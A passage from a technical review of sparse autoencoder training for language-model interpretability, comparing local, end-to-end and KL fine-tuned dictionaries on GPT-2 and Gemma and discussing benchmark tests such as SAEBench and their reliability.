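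Some researchers look for domain concepts in general dictionaries instead of training domain-specific ones. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) used a few latents at a time to predict which of 26 factors in US trade-secret law a passage contained. A method based on word frequencies also did well, so the latents may have tracked vocabulary instead of legal meaning. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a suite of dictionaries and devised a measure that identifies the most promising ones for safety topics before anyone describes their latents in detail. They then described 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. Such a measure could also help researchers choose between domain-only, add-on and oversampled dictionaries, which they have so far compared mainly by reconstruction.

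## Training a dictionary on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs are trained on broad text, as ordinary SAEs are, but with a different loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suspecting that ordinary SAEs learn more about the dataset's structure than about the model's computation. Menon and colleagues' experiments on formal languages give this some support, since most latents from standard training had no causal effect on their small models.

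Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach earlier with codebook features. They trained a codebook, which is similar to a dictionary, end to end, but had to train the language model along with it to get adequate performance. Their codebook therefore explains the altered model, which may work differently from the original. Braun and colleagues kept the original model frozen, so their dictionary has to fit it as it is.

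### The three losses

Let $x_l$ be the activation at layer $l$ of a model with $D$ layers, $f(x_l)$ the latents' strengths and $\hat{x}_l$ the reconstruction. Let $y$ be the model's original next-token probabilities and $\hat{y}$ its probabilities with the dictionary spliced in. Braun and colleagues compared

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|x_l - \hat{x}_l\|_2^2 + \phi\,\|f(x_l)\|_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x_l)\|_1,$$

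$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x_l)\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{D-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{D-1}\|\hat{x}_k - x_k\|_2^2.$$

The first is the standard loss, with $\phi$ as the sparsity coefficient. The second replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The third, the later-layer variant ("ds" means "downstream"), adds the squared differences between the activations at later layers with and without the dictionary. Braun and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 2.5 for dictionaries at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10, but did little tuning of this loss.

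Neither of the new losses has a term for reconstruction at the dictionary's own layer, since the sum starts at $l+1$. Braun and colleagues deliberately left this term out so that the dictionary could drop directions that have no effect later in the model.

In the residual stream, however, this omission makes less difference than it seems to, because an error at layer 6 persists at layer 7 unless the layer in between happens to cancel it. The later-layer terms therefore also encourage the dictionary to reconstruct layer 6, though less directly.

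### One training step

A step of end-to-end training goes as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on a passage. Record the activation at layer $l$ for every token, and the model's predictions.
2. Encode and decode each activation with the dictionary.
3. Put the reconstructions in place of the activations and run the remaining layers on them.
4. Compare the new predictions with the recorded ones. In the later-layer variant, compare the activations at later layers too.
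5. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the remaining layers to the dictionary, and update only the dictionary's weights.

The new losses differ most from local training in the fifth step. If the reconstruction has a small error $\varepsilon$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the reconstruction is $2\varepsilon$. For the KL divergence, it is approximately $F\varepsilon$, where $F$ is the sensitivity matrix introduced earlier. The dictionary therefore gets almost no correction from the KL divergence along directions that hardly affect the output, even if its error there is large.

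Steps 3 and 5 also slow training. On one A100 GPU, a layer-6 dictionary took 4 hours 45 minutes to train locally and about 11 hours 20 minutes with either new loss. At layer 2, the times were 3 hours 45 minutes and about 12 hours 30 minutes. Braun and colleagues report that training with the new losses took 2 to 3.5 times as long across the three layers they studied. The slowdown is smaller at later layers because fewer layers remain to be run after the dictionary.

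### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, just before layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero). Each dictionary had 46,080 latents, 60 for each of the 768 entries in the activation. They trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each from OpenWebText, about 410 million tokens in total. They used ReLU and an L1 penalty in all the dictionaries, and varied the strength of the penalty to get a range of L0 values for each loss.

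They examined three layer-6 dictionaries with similar cross-entropy gaps in detail:

| Loss | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end dictionaries needed roughly half as many active latents, or fewer, for about the same increase in the model's loss. The increase isn't negligible for any of the dictionaries. GPT-2 small's own loss on the test text was 3.139, so an increase of 0.145 raises its perplexity from about 23 to about 27.

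Braun and colleagues report that, at equal L0, both end-to-end types had less than 45% of the local dictionary's cross-entropy gap. They calculated this at layer 6 by interpolating between dictionaries over L0 values from 50 to 300. The table shows how the advantage varies by layer, using the cross-entropy gaps of individual dictionaries with similar L0 values (in brackets).

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
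|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 10, the end-to-end gaps are 65% and 71% of the local gap. That is still a clear improvement, but the 45% figure doesn't hold throughout the model.

Extra compute doesn't explain the end-to-end dictionaries' advantage, since raising the local dictionary's width to 76,800 latents, or doubling its training text, made no noticeable difference. Braun and colleagues had also chosen the architecture and most training settings to suit local dictionaries, then reused them for the end-to-end ones. The later-layer variant slightly outperformed the basic end-to-end dictionary at layer 2, although adding terms to a loss shouldn't normally improve the part that was already there. This may be because the basic dictionary was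 still improving at 800,000 passages.

The L1 penalty is a more serious problem for the comparison. It makes active latents too weak, as the earlier example with one latent showed. A locally trained dictionary passes these weakened activations straight into the model, while end-to-end training adjusts the dictionary for their effect on the output. A TopK or JumpReLU dictionary avoids much of the weakening even when it isn't trained with a loss on the model's output, so it would have been a stronger baseline. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later used TopK with the same sparsity for both its local and end-to-end dictionaries to make the comparison fair.

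Braun and colleagues regard fewer live latents as better, other things being equal, because a smaller dictionary is a shorter explanation. They counted a latent as live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens, so a latent for something that appears once in a million tokens has about a 60% chance of counting as dead. Higher learning rates also lowered the count for all three losses and, up to a point, had little effect on the gap. A drop from 26,000 live latents to 15,000 could be bad for someone looking for rare concepts, but the experiments don't show whether the smaller dictionaries left any out.

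### What the end-to-end dictionaries leave out

One group of latents at layer 10 is close to a real case of feature A, the large feature with little influence in the earlier invented example. The local dictionary had 593 latents that pointed away from the direction along which activations vary most, while the later-layer variant had 2. This direction is almost exactly that of the enormous activations GPT-2 small has on the first token of every passage.

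The later-layer variant reconstructed the direction almost perfectly on the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction, but the correlation on other tokens was only 0.262. To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the activations' component along this direction with the component from another passage, on all tokens but the first. The model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. So the local dictionary had used latents on variation that barely affects the model's predictions, as expected from the importance argument. But the 593 latents were only about 2% of the live ones, so they account for little of the overall saving.

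Some of the rest comes from less feature splitting, which is when a dictionary divides one broad latent into many narrow ones. At layer 6, the later-layer variant had latents for "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts, while the local dictionary had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by", "Posted by" and "killed by". In another region of the same map, 67 local latents but only 3 from the variant promoted words that open a new sentence or paragraph, such as "Moreover" and "However".

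Split latents tend to point in similar directions, so Braun and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and that of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average similarity was 0.04 higher in the local dictionary than in the later-layer variant, and 0.166 higher than in the basic end-to-end one.

But users don't always want fewer narrow latents. If "killed by" matters for the behaviour under study, the local dictionary is more convenient, even though the distinction has little effect on the average prediction. The variant also had more latents than the local dictionary in one region, 48 compared with 2. That region was devoted mostly to the marker between documents and to line breaks.

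### Interpretability scores

Braun and colleagues scored between 198 and 201 randomly chosen latents per dictionary, using the automated interpretability score described earlier. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted activity from them. The table shows how much higher the later-layer variant scored than the local dictionary, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Layer | At similar L0 | At similar cross-entropy gap |
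|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At similar L0 the scores show no detectable difference, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest one. At similar gaps the later-layer variant scores better in two of three layers, but in those comparisons it also has about half the L0, and sparser dictionaries may be easier to describe. The output loss probably doesn't make latents easier to interpret in itself, but lets a trainer use a sparser dictionary at a similar gap. Braun and colleagues made these comparisons only for the later-layer variant, so the scores are not evidence about the basic end-to-end dictionary.

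### Why many dictionaries fit equally well

The main danger of an output loss follows from how little it constrains the activation. Let $h$ be the part of the model after the dictionary, so that $y = h(x)$. Let $\delta$ be any shift in the reconstruction that leaves the output the same:

$$h(\hat{x} + \delta) = h(\hat{x}) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{KL}\big(h(\hat{x}+\delta),\, y\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(h(\hat{x}),\, y\big),$$

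$$\text{while}\quad \|x - (\hat{x}+\delta)\|_2^2 = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + 2\,(\hat{x}-x)\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The first line holds for every such shift, so the output loss is the same for a dictionary that produces $\hat{x}$ and one that produces $\hat{x}+\delta$. The second line shows that the local loss generally differs between them. When the shift leaves the output nearly unchanged, the output loss can differ too, but it favours the right dictionary only weakly.

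A shift can leave the output unchanged in two ways. The later layers may not respond to it, as with the component at layer 10 that had almost no effect. Dropping such a component is harmless and is the purpose of the method. Alternatively, the later layers may respond but compute the same prediction in a different way. The dictionary then preserves the model's prediction but changes how the model computes it, so an explanation built from the dictionary's latents would describe the wrong computation.

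A dictionary trained on a model's output can reproduce a prediction through a different mechanism from the model's. Suppose one neuron in a later layer reads the first entry of the activation and another reads the second. Each raises the score of the token "Paris" by the same amount, and nothing else reads either entry. On a certain passage the model's entries are $(1, 0)$, so the first neuron raises the score. A dictionary that outputs $(0, 1)$ gives the same prediction through the second neuron, with a KL divergence of zero and a squared error of 2. Switching off the latent that produces this output would lower the score of "Paris", so even an intervention would seem to confirm the false account that the model used the second neuron.

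### Evidence that the routes differ

The basic end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 reconstructed activations much worse than the local one at every later layer, although their cross-entropy gaps were the same. This would be expected if the end-to-end dictionary caused the model to reach its output through different computations. Karvonen gives the same explanation for why training on KL divergence alone worsens reconstruction.

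Much of the error is in the length of the vector. Braun and colleagues divided the length of each reconstruction by that of the original activation and averaged over all tokens except the first in each passage:

| Loss | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| End-to-end | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Layer normalisation partly compensates for this shrinkage by rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before each sublayer. A sublayer that receives the right direction at 15% of the right length computes the same output as usual. But it adds that output, at full size, to a residual stream that is now much too small, so later layers receive a different balance of old and new information. Shrinkage also accounts for only part of the error. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before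 comparing them, the end-to-end dictionaries explained far more variance than before, but still less than the local dictionary. Both end-to-end types also reproduced the direction of the activation at the dictionary's own layer less accurately than the local dictionary did.

Lee and Heimersheim independently studied these errors in the layer-6 dictionaries. They moved each activation in the direction of its reconstruction by increasing distances, up to 101 (two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average). With local dictionaries, the model's predictions changed about as much as they did for the improved random baseline described earlier. With both types of end-to-end dictionary, the predictions changed little at first, but the change grew steeply from a distance of around 50.

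End-to-end training thus seems to have put its errors where they have little effect on the model's output, which is what the loss is designed to encourage. But a distorted latent that is harmless in ordinary use may matter in a steering experiment, where researchers often push activations well beyond their normal range.

Braun and colleagues also trained pairs of dictionaries with different random seeds and, for each latent in one, found the latent in the other with the most similar decoder direction. The local dictionaries had similar latents across seeds, but the basic end-to-end dictionaries had quite different ones, though their L0 values and gaps were similar.

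Decoder directions alone don't fully settle whether two seeds learned different latents, because two latents could be active on the same tokens and have directions that differ only in ways that don't affect the model. A later informal check compared the sets of tokens on which latents were active, and again found much less overlap between seeds for the basic end-to-end dictionaries than for locally trained ones. Local training can also produce different latents from different seeds, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that good functional scores don't guarantee reproducible latents, but in the GPT-2 experiments the latents were clearly less reproducible with the basic output loss.

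### How far the later-layer terms repair this

In the invented example with "Paris", the two entries stay in the residual stream after the neurons have read them. The next layer's activation therefore contains $(0, 1)$ where the original had $(1, 0)$, and the later-layer term penalises the difference. In general, this term gives detours a large penalty unless they change the activations only slightly.

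The results at layer 6 fit this. In later layers, the variant's reconstruction errors were almost the same as the local dictionary's. Two training runs with different seeds produced similar latents. The variant had a higher L0 (36.8 instead of 27.5) but a somewhat smaller cross-entropy gap. Training the variant takes no longer than training with the basic loss, so there is little reason to use the basic loss when the aim is to understand the model's computation.

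The variant differs from a local dictionary in more than efficiency. The similarity between its latents and their closest local counterparts had two peaks, with many latents having a near match and a separate group pointing in very different directions. That group could contain the influential features that local training misses, or artefacts of the output loss. Braun and colleagues looked at regions of the map where one type of latent dominated, but they didn't test which explanation is right.

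The repair is also limited because squared error at later layers ranks directions by size, just as it does at the dictionary's own layer. A small change adds little to the error even if it sends the computation along another route. Conversely, the dictionary will again devote latents to a large but unimportant direction if it persists through the model, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may bring back less important features. The variant is a compromise between the two criteria, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

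### Goodhart's law

Before this work, researchers used the cross-entropy gap to evaluate dictionaries trained on a different objective. One objection to training on nearly the same quantity is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Braun and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance. If that is the goal, it makes sense to optimise proxies for it directly.

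This is a fair defence of the loss, but not of the evaluation. For a local dictionary, a small gap is some evidence that the latents capture what the model uses, because training didn't optimise the gap. For an end-to-end dictionary, it mainly shows that training worked. In the "Paris" example, the gap is zero but the account of the computation is wrong. The same problem applies to the later-layer variant, which was also trained to achieve its low errors in later layers. Evidence from outside the loss, such as interpretability scores and agreement between seeds, counts for more.

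By that standard, the results are mixed. Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end latents had no stronger effects than local ones, which counts against the output loss.

Braun and colleagues added another outside test in the NeurIPS version of their paper. It uses four sentence patterns, with 1,000 examples each, in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Faithfulness is how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remains when the dictionary is spliced in. A score of 100% means no change, and scores above 100% mean the model became more confident.

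No loss was consistently best, and Braun and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training had no obvious benefit on these tasks. They add that such results may be very noisy and that it might take many more tasks to tell the losses apart. In a rough average of their figures over the twelve combinations of layer and sentence pattern, at similar L0, the basic end-to-end dictionaries missed 100% by an average of 3.6 percentage points, the later-layer variants by 7.0 and the local dictionaries by 8.5. These averages are weak evidence at best, because most of the local dictionaries' shortfall comes from layer 10 and there is only one dictionary for each loss and layer.

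At layer 6, they also kept only the latents with the largest effects on the task and set the rest to their average values. The basic end-to-end dictionary needed comparatively few latents to reach high faithfulness, while the curves for the local dictionary and the later-layer variant were roughly similar to each other. In both tests, the loss with the least reproducible latents looks best, but most of its advantage disappears when terms are added to make the latents reproducible. One explanation is that the detours are efficient, since a dictionary that doesn't have to follow the model's own route can take a shorter one.

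### Whether the encoder makes predictions of its own

An output loss could also reward the dictionary for doing some of the model's computation. An SAE is a neural network with one hidden layer, and the SAEs in these experiments had 46,080 hidden units, 15 times as many as each MLP layer in GPT-2 small. Suppose the model recognises the start of a well-known phrase by layer 6 and retrieves the missing word in layers 7 to 9. A layer-6 dictionary could learn a latent that detects the phrase and whose decoder direction already promotes the missing word. The prediction would be right, but a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had retrieved the word by layer 6 instead of layer 9.

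Local training doesn't reward this, since the word isn't in the activation the dictionary has to reconstruct. End-to-end training does reward it if the shortcut uses fewer active latents. But the encoder processes one token's activation at a time, so it can't gather information from other tokens the way attention layers do. It is also trained to match the model's predictions, errors included, so predicting the text more accurately than the model wouldn't lower its loss.

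Braun and colleagues don't test for such shortcuts. The basic end-to-end dictionary's large errors at later layers could come from shortcuts, but shrinking and harmless shifts would also produce large errors. The later-layer terms should discourage shortcuts, because a word that appears in the activations too early counts as an error. A more direct test would be to freeze a local dictionary's encoder and train only the decoder on the model's output. If most of the improvement remained, the encoder couldn't be responsible for it.

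### Small models and larger ones

The evidence comes from GPT-2 small and from a one-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. On the smaller model, Braun and colleagues mostly compared the local and basic end-to-end losses, at a single layer, and again found a clear improvement with the end-to-end loss. They trained a few dictionaries with a second seed and got similar scores, but training took too much compute for them to test whether the differences between losses are statistically significant across seeds.

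Some of the findings should carry over to larger models. At any model size, a dictionary trained to preserve the output will preserve it better than one trained for another objective, as long as training works. The argument that many dictionaries give the same output doesn't depend on size either. It may be stronger for a model with many layers after the dictionary, because those layers have more ways to compensate for a shift.

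The size of the advantage can't be carried over in the same way. It varies even between layers 2 and 10 of one small model, and it might be smaller against a TopK baseline. The finding that interpretability doesn't suffer is based on about 200 latents per dictionary, described and scored by language models that are now old.

The extra training time would probably grow in a much larger model with a relatively small dictionary, because the language model would account for most of the computation. For a layer-6 dictionary in a 12-layer model, end-to-end training runs all 12 layers once, runs the last 6 again, and then passes the gradient back through those 6. That is roughly 24 passes through a layer, compared with 6 for local training. At layer 2, the count is 32 compared with 2. Braun and colleagues saw smaller ratios partly because their dictionaries were more than half the size of the language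 model, and the dictionary itself requires the same computation under any loss. Local training also allows activations to be saved and reused for many dictionaries.

Later work has mostly modified the method or used it as a baseline. No one seems to have fully repeated the GPT-2 comparison, with its tests of seeds and later layers, on a much larger model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use output losses again, but on a model with 67 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2 small. Their method splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. They compare it with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

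Bushnaq and colleagues report that methods trained end to end are less robust than theirs when the evaluation protocol differs from the one used in training. They are evaluating their own new method, and the comparison involves transcoders rather than SAEs, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about equivalent dictionaries. An output loss constrains a dictionary only under its training conditions, so two dictionaries that produce the same output under those conditions can behave differently when they are spliced into the model in another way.

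## Short fine-tunes, other downstream objectives and benchmark scores

Karvonen tested whether a dictionary needs the slow end-to-end loss throughout training, and found that using it only for a short phase at the end improves the model's predictions about as much. This reduces the compute needed to train with output losses, but it also casts doubt on what earlier training with those losses had achieved.

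### The last 25 million tokens

Karvonen trains a dictionary on reconstruction as usual, then switches to a loss that combines squared error and KL divergence for the final 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

Training recalculates $\alpha$ on every batch, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero.

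Suppose a batch has a squared error of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.5. Then $\alpha$ is 400, each term in the brackets is 200, and the loss is 200, the same as the squared error alone. Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the second term would just be another copy of the squared error. With $\alpha$ fixed at 400, lowering the KL divergence by 1%, to 0.495, lowers the loss by 1, and so does lowering the squared error by 1%, to 198. Equal percentage improvements in the two terms always count equally because $\alpha$ is recomputed for each batch. It becomes 300, for example, if the next batch has a squared error of 180 and a KL divergence of 0.6.

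Karvonen saw the ratio between the two losses vary from 50 to 1,000, so a fixed weight would need retuning for each model. Keeping the total loss at its old scale also lets a ReLU dictionary keep its sparsity penalty. L0 still drifted slightly, so he adjusted the penalty by 0.1% per step to correct it.

Karvonen uses "end-to-end" to mean training with this combined loss from the start. Braun and colleagues' losses have no term for reconstruction at the dictionary's own layer, so results for one kind of end-to-end dictionary may not apply to the other. The extra term doesn't seem to raise the validation loss, which was almost identical when Karvonen fine-tuned a dictionary on KL divergence alone. Without the term, however, the squared error was much worse, as expected from the earlier argument about equivalent dictionaries.

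### Results and cost

For the main comparison, Karvonen trained TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents on 500 million tokens. Some used reconstruction loss alone, some used the combined loss throughout, and some used the combined loss only for a short fine-tune on the last 5% of tokens. Across his experiments, the short fine-tune cut the cross-entropy gap by 20–50%. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time.

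With 20 active latents, fine-tuning did worse than full training and had not converged. Karvonen suggests that very sparse dictionaries may need more tokens or a different learning rate. He found that reducing the learning rate to zero during fine-tuning was important, but his appendix gives a constant rate for this comparison, so a better schedule might close the gap. With 160 active latents, reconstruction alone did as well as full end-to-end training or slightly better. He speculates that reconstruction is a simpler objective and is good enough when many latents are active.

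The savings grow when someone trains several dictionaries. Karvonen's example is six dictionaries at a model's middle layer. To collect activations for reconstruction, the model can stop at that layer, and one pass over the text serves all six. A KL loss needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which he counts as 4 times the compute. Running the whole model instead of half of it doubles this, and separate runs for six dictionaries multiply it by six:

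$$4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48.$$

This is an upper limit, because the second forward pass can start at the middle layer and a frozen model needs no gradients for its own weights. These two reductions roughly halve the figure, to 24.

Even at the full factor of 48, if the more compute-intensive loss is used for 5% of the tokens, collecting activations takes only $0.95 + 0.05 \times 48 = 3.35$ times as much compute as with reconstruction alone. That is 93% less than full end-to-end training takes. With a budget of 5 billion tokens, fine-tuning on 25 million tokens would add only about a quarter to the compute.

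### Why different repairs overlap

Karvonen also tried other ways to shrink the gap. Several used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones, so there are few numbers to train. He added LoRA adapters to the language model and, separately, to the dictionary. He also placed a small linear layer or a small neural network after the dictionary, and either one gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning the dictionary. Adding either to a dictionary he had already fine-tuned gave almost no further benefit.

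If two repairs correct unrelated errors, their benefits should roughly add up, so a repair that closes 40% of the gap and another that closes 25% should together close about 65%. If the total stays near 40%, the smaller repair is probably correcting part of the same error as the larger one. Karvonen concludes that dictionaries trained on reconstruction share a source of error that is easy to correct.

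The adapters on the dictionary itself support this. An adapter of rank 2 captured more than half the benefit of a full fine-tune. The decoder of such a dictionary has about 151 million weights (2,304 entries for each of 65,536 latents), while a rank-2 change to it has only about 136,000 adjustable numbers. It has the form

$$\Delta W_{\text{dec}} = u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top,$$

so each latent's direction can shift only within the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$. The same plane serves all 65,536 latents. A rank-2 change to the encoder is similarly limited, since it can shift the latents' scores only according to two readings of the activation. Neither can give thousands of latents new and separate meanings.

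Karvonen doesn't identify the error. An L1 penalty can't have caused it by weakening active latents, because the dictionaries in these experiments were TopK. It may be a small error along a few directions to which the output is very sensitive. Such an error would add little to the squared error, and any of the repairs could correct it. The rest of the gap may come from information that the active latents don't contain, which would explain why combining repairs helps so little.

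A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that output training has found different or more important features, because a dictionary with nearly the same latents can achieve much of the improvement. In three of the four kinds of dictionary that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder, so the latents probably stayed active on much the same text. Some of the efficiency that Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2 could have come from correcting a similar error, although their ReLU dictionaries also had the L1 problem. Full end-to-end training might still find different features, even if it doesn't need them to shrink the gap, but researchers would have to test the latents themselves to find out.

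### What the benchmark tests measure

*SAEBench* was designed for such comparisons, because better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably make a dictionary more useful. Its main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on the usual reconstruction measures but separated concepts much better. Five of the benchmark's tests are most relevant here.

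Sparse probing tests whether a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, corresponds to one latent or a few. It selects the latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy with a single latent means the dictionary has isolated the concept well.

RAVEL measures whether an intervention can change one fact without changing related ones. For instance, it transfers some latents' values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at avoiding side effects.

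Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the automated form of SHIFT described earlier, with a fixed number of latents switched off.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to several classes at once. Researchers train a classifier for each profession, for example, and then switch off the latents most relevant to one of them, such as nursing. If this lowers accuracy for nurses by 30 percentage points and accuracy for other professions by an average of 4, the difference is 26 points. A larger difference gives the dictionary a better score.

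Feature absorption is a fault that sparsity encourages when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary can activate one fewer latent by building the mammal direction into its pig latent. Its mammal latent then doesn't activate on pigs, so it works on most mammals but fails unpredictably on a few. The test checks for such gaps in latents that detect a word's first letter.

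### Scores of output-trained dictionaries

Karvonen ran these tests on dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The table compares each type with dictionaries trained on reconstruction alone. A dash means he doesn't single out a change. He made the fine-tuned dictionaries in the last two columns by training dictionaries from the *SAEBench* collection for another 15 million tokens.

| Test | Full end-to-end | Fine-tuned ReLU | Fine-tuned TopK |
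|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | – | better | – |
| RAVEL | worse | better | worse |
| SCR | worse | worse | better |
| TPP | worse | worse | better |
| Absorption | worse | – | – |

The full end-to-end dictionaries did notably worse on four tests, although their cross-entropy was similar. Fine-tuning gave mixed results, with large changes for ReLU dictionaries and smaller, less consistent ones for TopK. Karvonen suggests that ReLU dictionaries had more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less accurately and suffer from the L1 penalty.

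The low end-to-end scores could mean that the features are worse. A dictionary that reaches the right output through different computations from the model's own would probably have latents that don't match the model's concepts. Karvonen offers a more practical explanation. A KL loss needs whole passages in order, so neighbouring tokens in a batch are related, whereas reconstruction training normally shuffles activations from many passages. But the reconstruction-trained dictionaries in this comparison saw the same text in the same unshuffled order. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, raising the batch from 2 passages to 32 made no significant difference to the scores. Unshuffled text is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

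The tests could instead be at fault. Karvonen points out that they favour features that are separate and easy to interpret, while the representations a model uses may be more entangled. This explanation is most plausible for SCR and TPP, which apply separate classifiers to the dictionary's reconstructions and never run the rest of the language model, so they don't measure a latent's effect on the model's output. It is less plausible for RAVEL, which intervenes on latents and measures how the model's predictions change. Even so, people chose which facts should be separable, and the model may not represent a city's country separately from its language.

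A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on much of this evidence. Chanin repeated the tests on unchanged dictionaries, tracked scores during training, and checked some tests on synthetic data with known features. SCR and TPP failed several checks. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the dictionaries worse. On synthetic data, a dictionary of the exact true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries, even with only 10 latents switched off. Chanin recommends against using either test.

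This may explain why, in Karvonen's results, fine-tuning improved SCR and TPP for the TopK dictionaries from the *SAEBench* collection but made both slightly worse for the dictionaries he trained from scratch.

Without SCR and TPP, the remaining evidence against full end-to-end dictionaries comes from RAVEL and absorption. Chanin did not audit the absorption test. The overall RAVEL score was among the most repeatable, and differences above about 0.004 were larger than the noise from rerunning the test on one dictionary. But a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features because it needs a real language model. The worse RAVEL scores are the best evidence that full end-to-end training makes latents less suitable for changing one fact at a time, but they don't show that the latents are a less faithful account of the model's computation.

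### Adapting the model to the dictionary

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark adapt the language model to an already trained dictionary. They insert the dictionary into the model, add low-rank adapters to the model's attention and MLP layers, and train only the adapters. The loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the dictionary in place.

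Training on 15 million tokens this way closed 30–55% of the cross-entropy gap for Gemma Scope dictionaries. Only the layers after the dictionary were adapted, because these dictionaries use JumpReLU and changing earlier layers could have altered the number of active latents. Adapting just the first layer after the dictionary gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all of them, which again suggests that the error is simple.

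Chen and colleagues also compared training times with those of end-to-end dictionaries, which they trained on KL divergence alone. Both methods used TopK with 64 active latents. The table gives the hours needed to reach a given next-token loss with the dictionary spliced in.

| Model | Loss reached | Adapted model | End-to-end dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.57 | 12 | 243 |
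| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.70 | 70 | 156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 |

The adapted models were 2 to 20 times faster, but on Llama the end-to-end dictionary eventually reached a lower loss. The largest speed-ups may be overestimates, because the end-to-end runs had not converged after more than a week and Chen and colleagues did not tune their learning rate.

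One objection is that the method changes the model being studied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that anyone who inserts a dictionary is already studying an altered model, and that their adapters bring it closer to the original. Their measurements partly support this reply. With the adapters, activations in the layers after the dictionary were slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapters don't seem to make the model compute its output in a different way.

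But being closer on average doesn't make an explanation correct. If the dictionary drops a feature, adapted layers can learn to predict it from the remaining latents. A researcher tracing the computation would then find a mechanism that exists only in the adapters. The loss also rose on 37% of tokens. With the dictionary removed, the adapted models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed from the originals by roughly a point or less, up for two sizes of Gemma 2 and down for one. These changes are small, but the adapters may still have altered the rare behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

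The audit also makes the benchmark improvements less convincing. The single-latent sparse probing score rose by 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760, but Chanin found that a reliable comparison on a similar dictionary needs a difference of 0.035. The clearest gains were on SCR and TPP.

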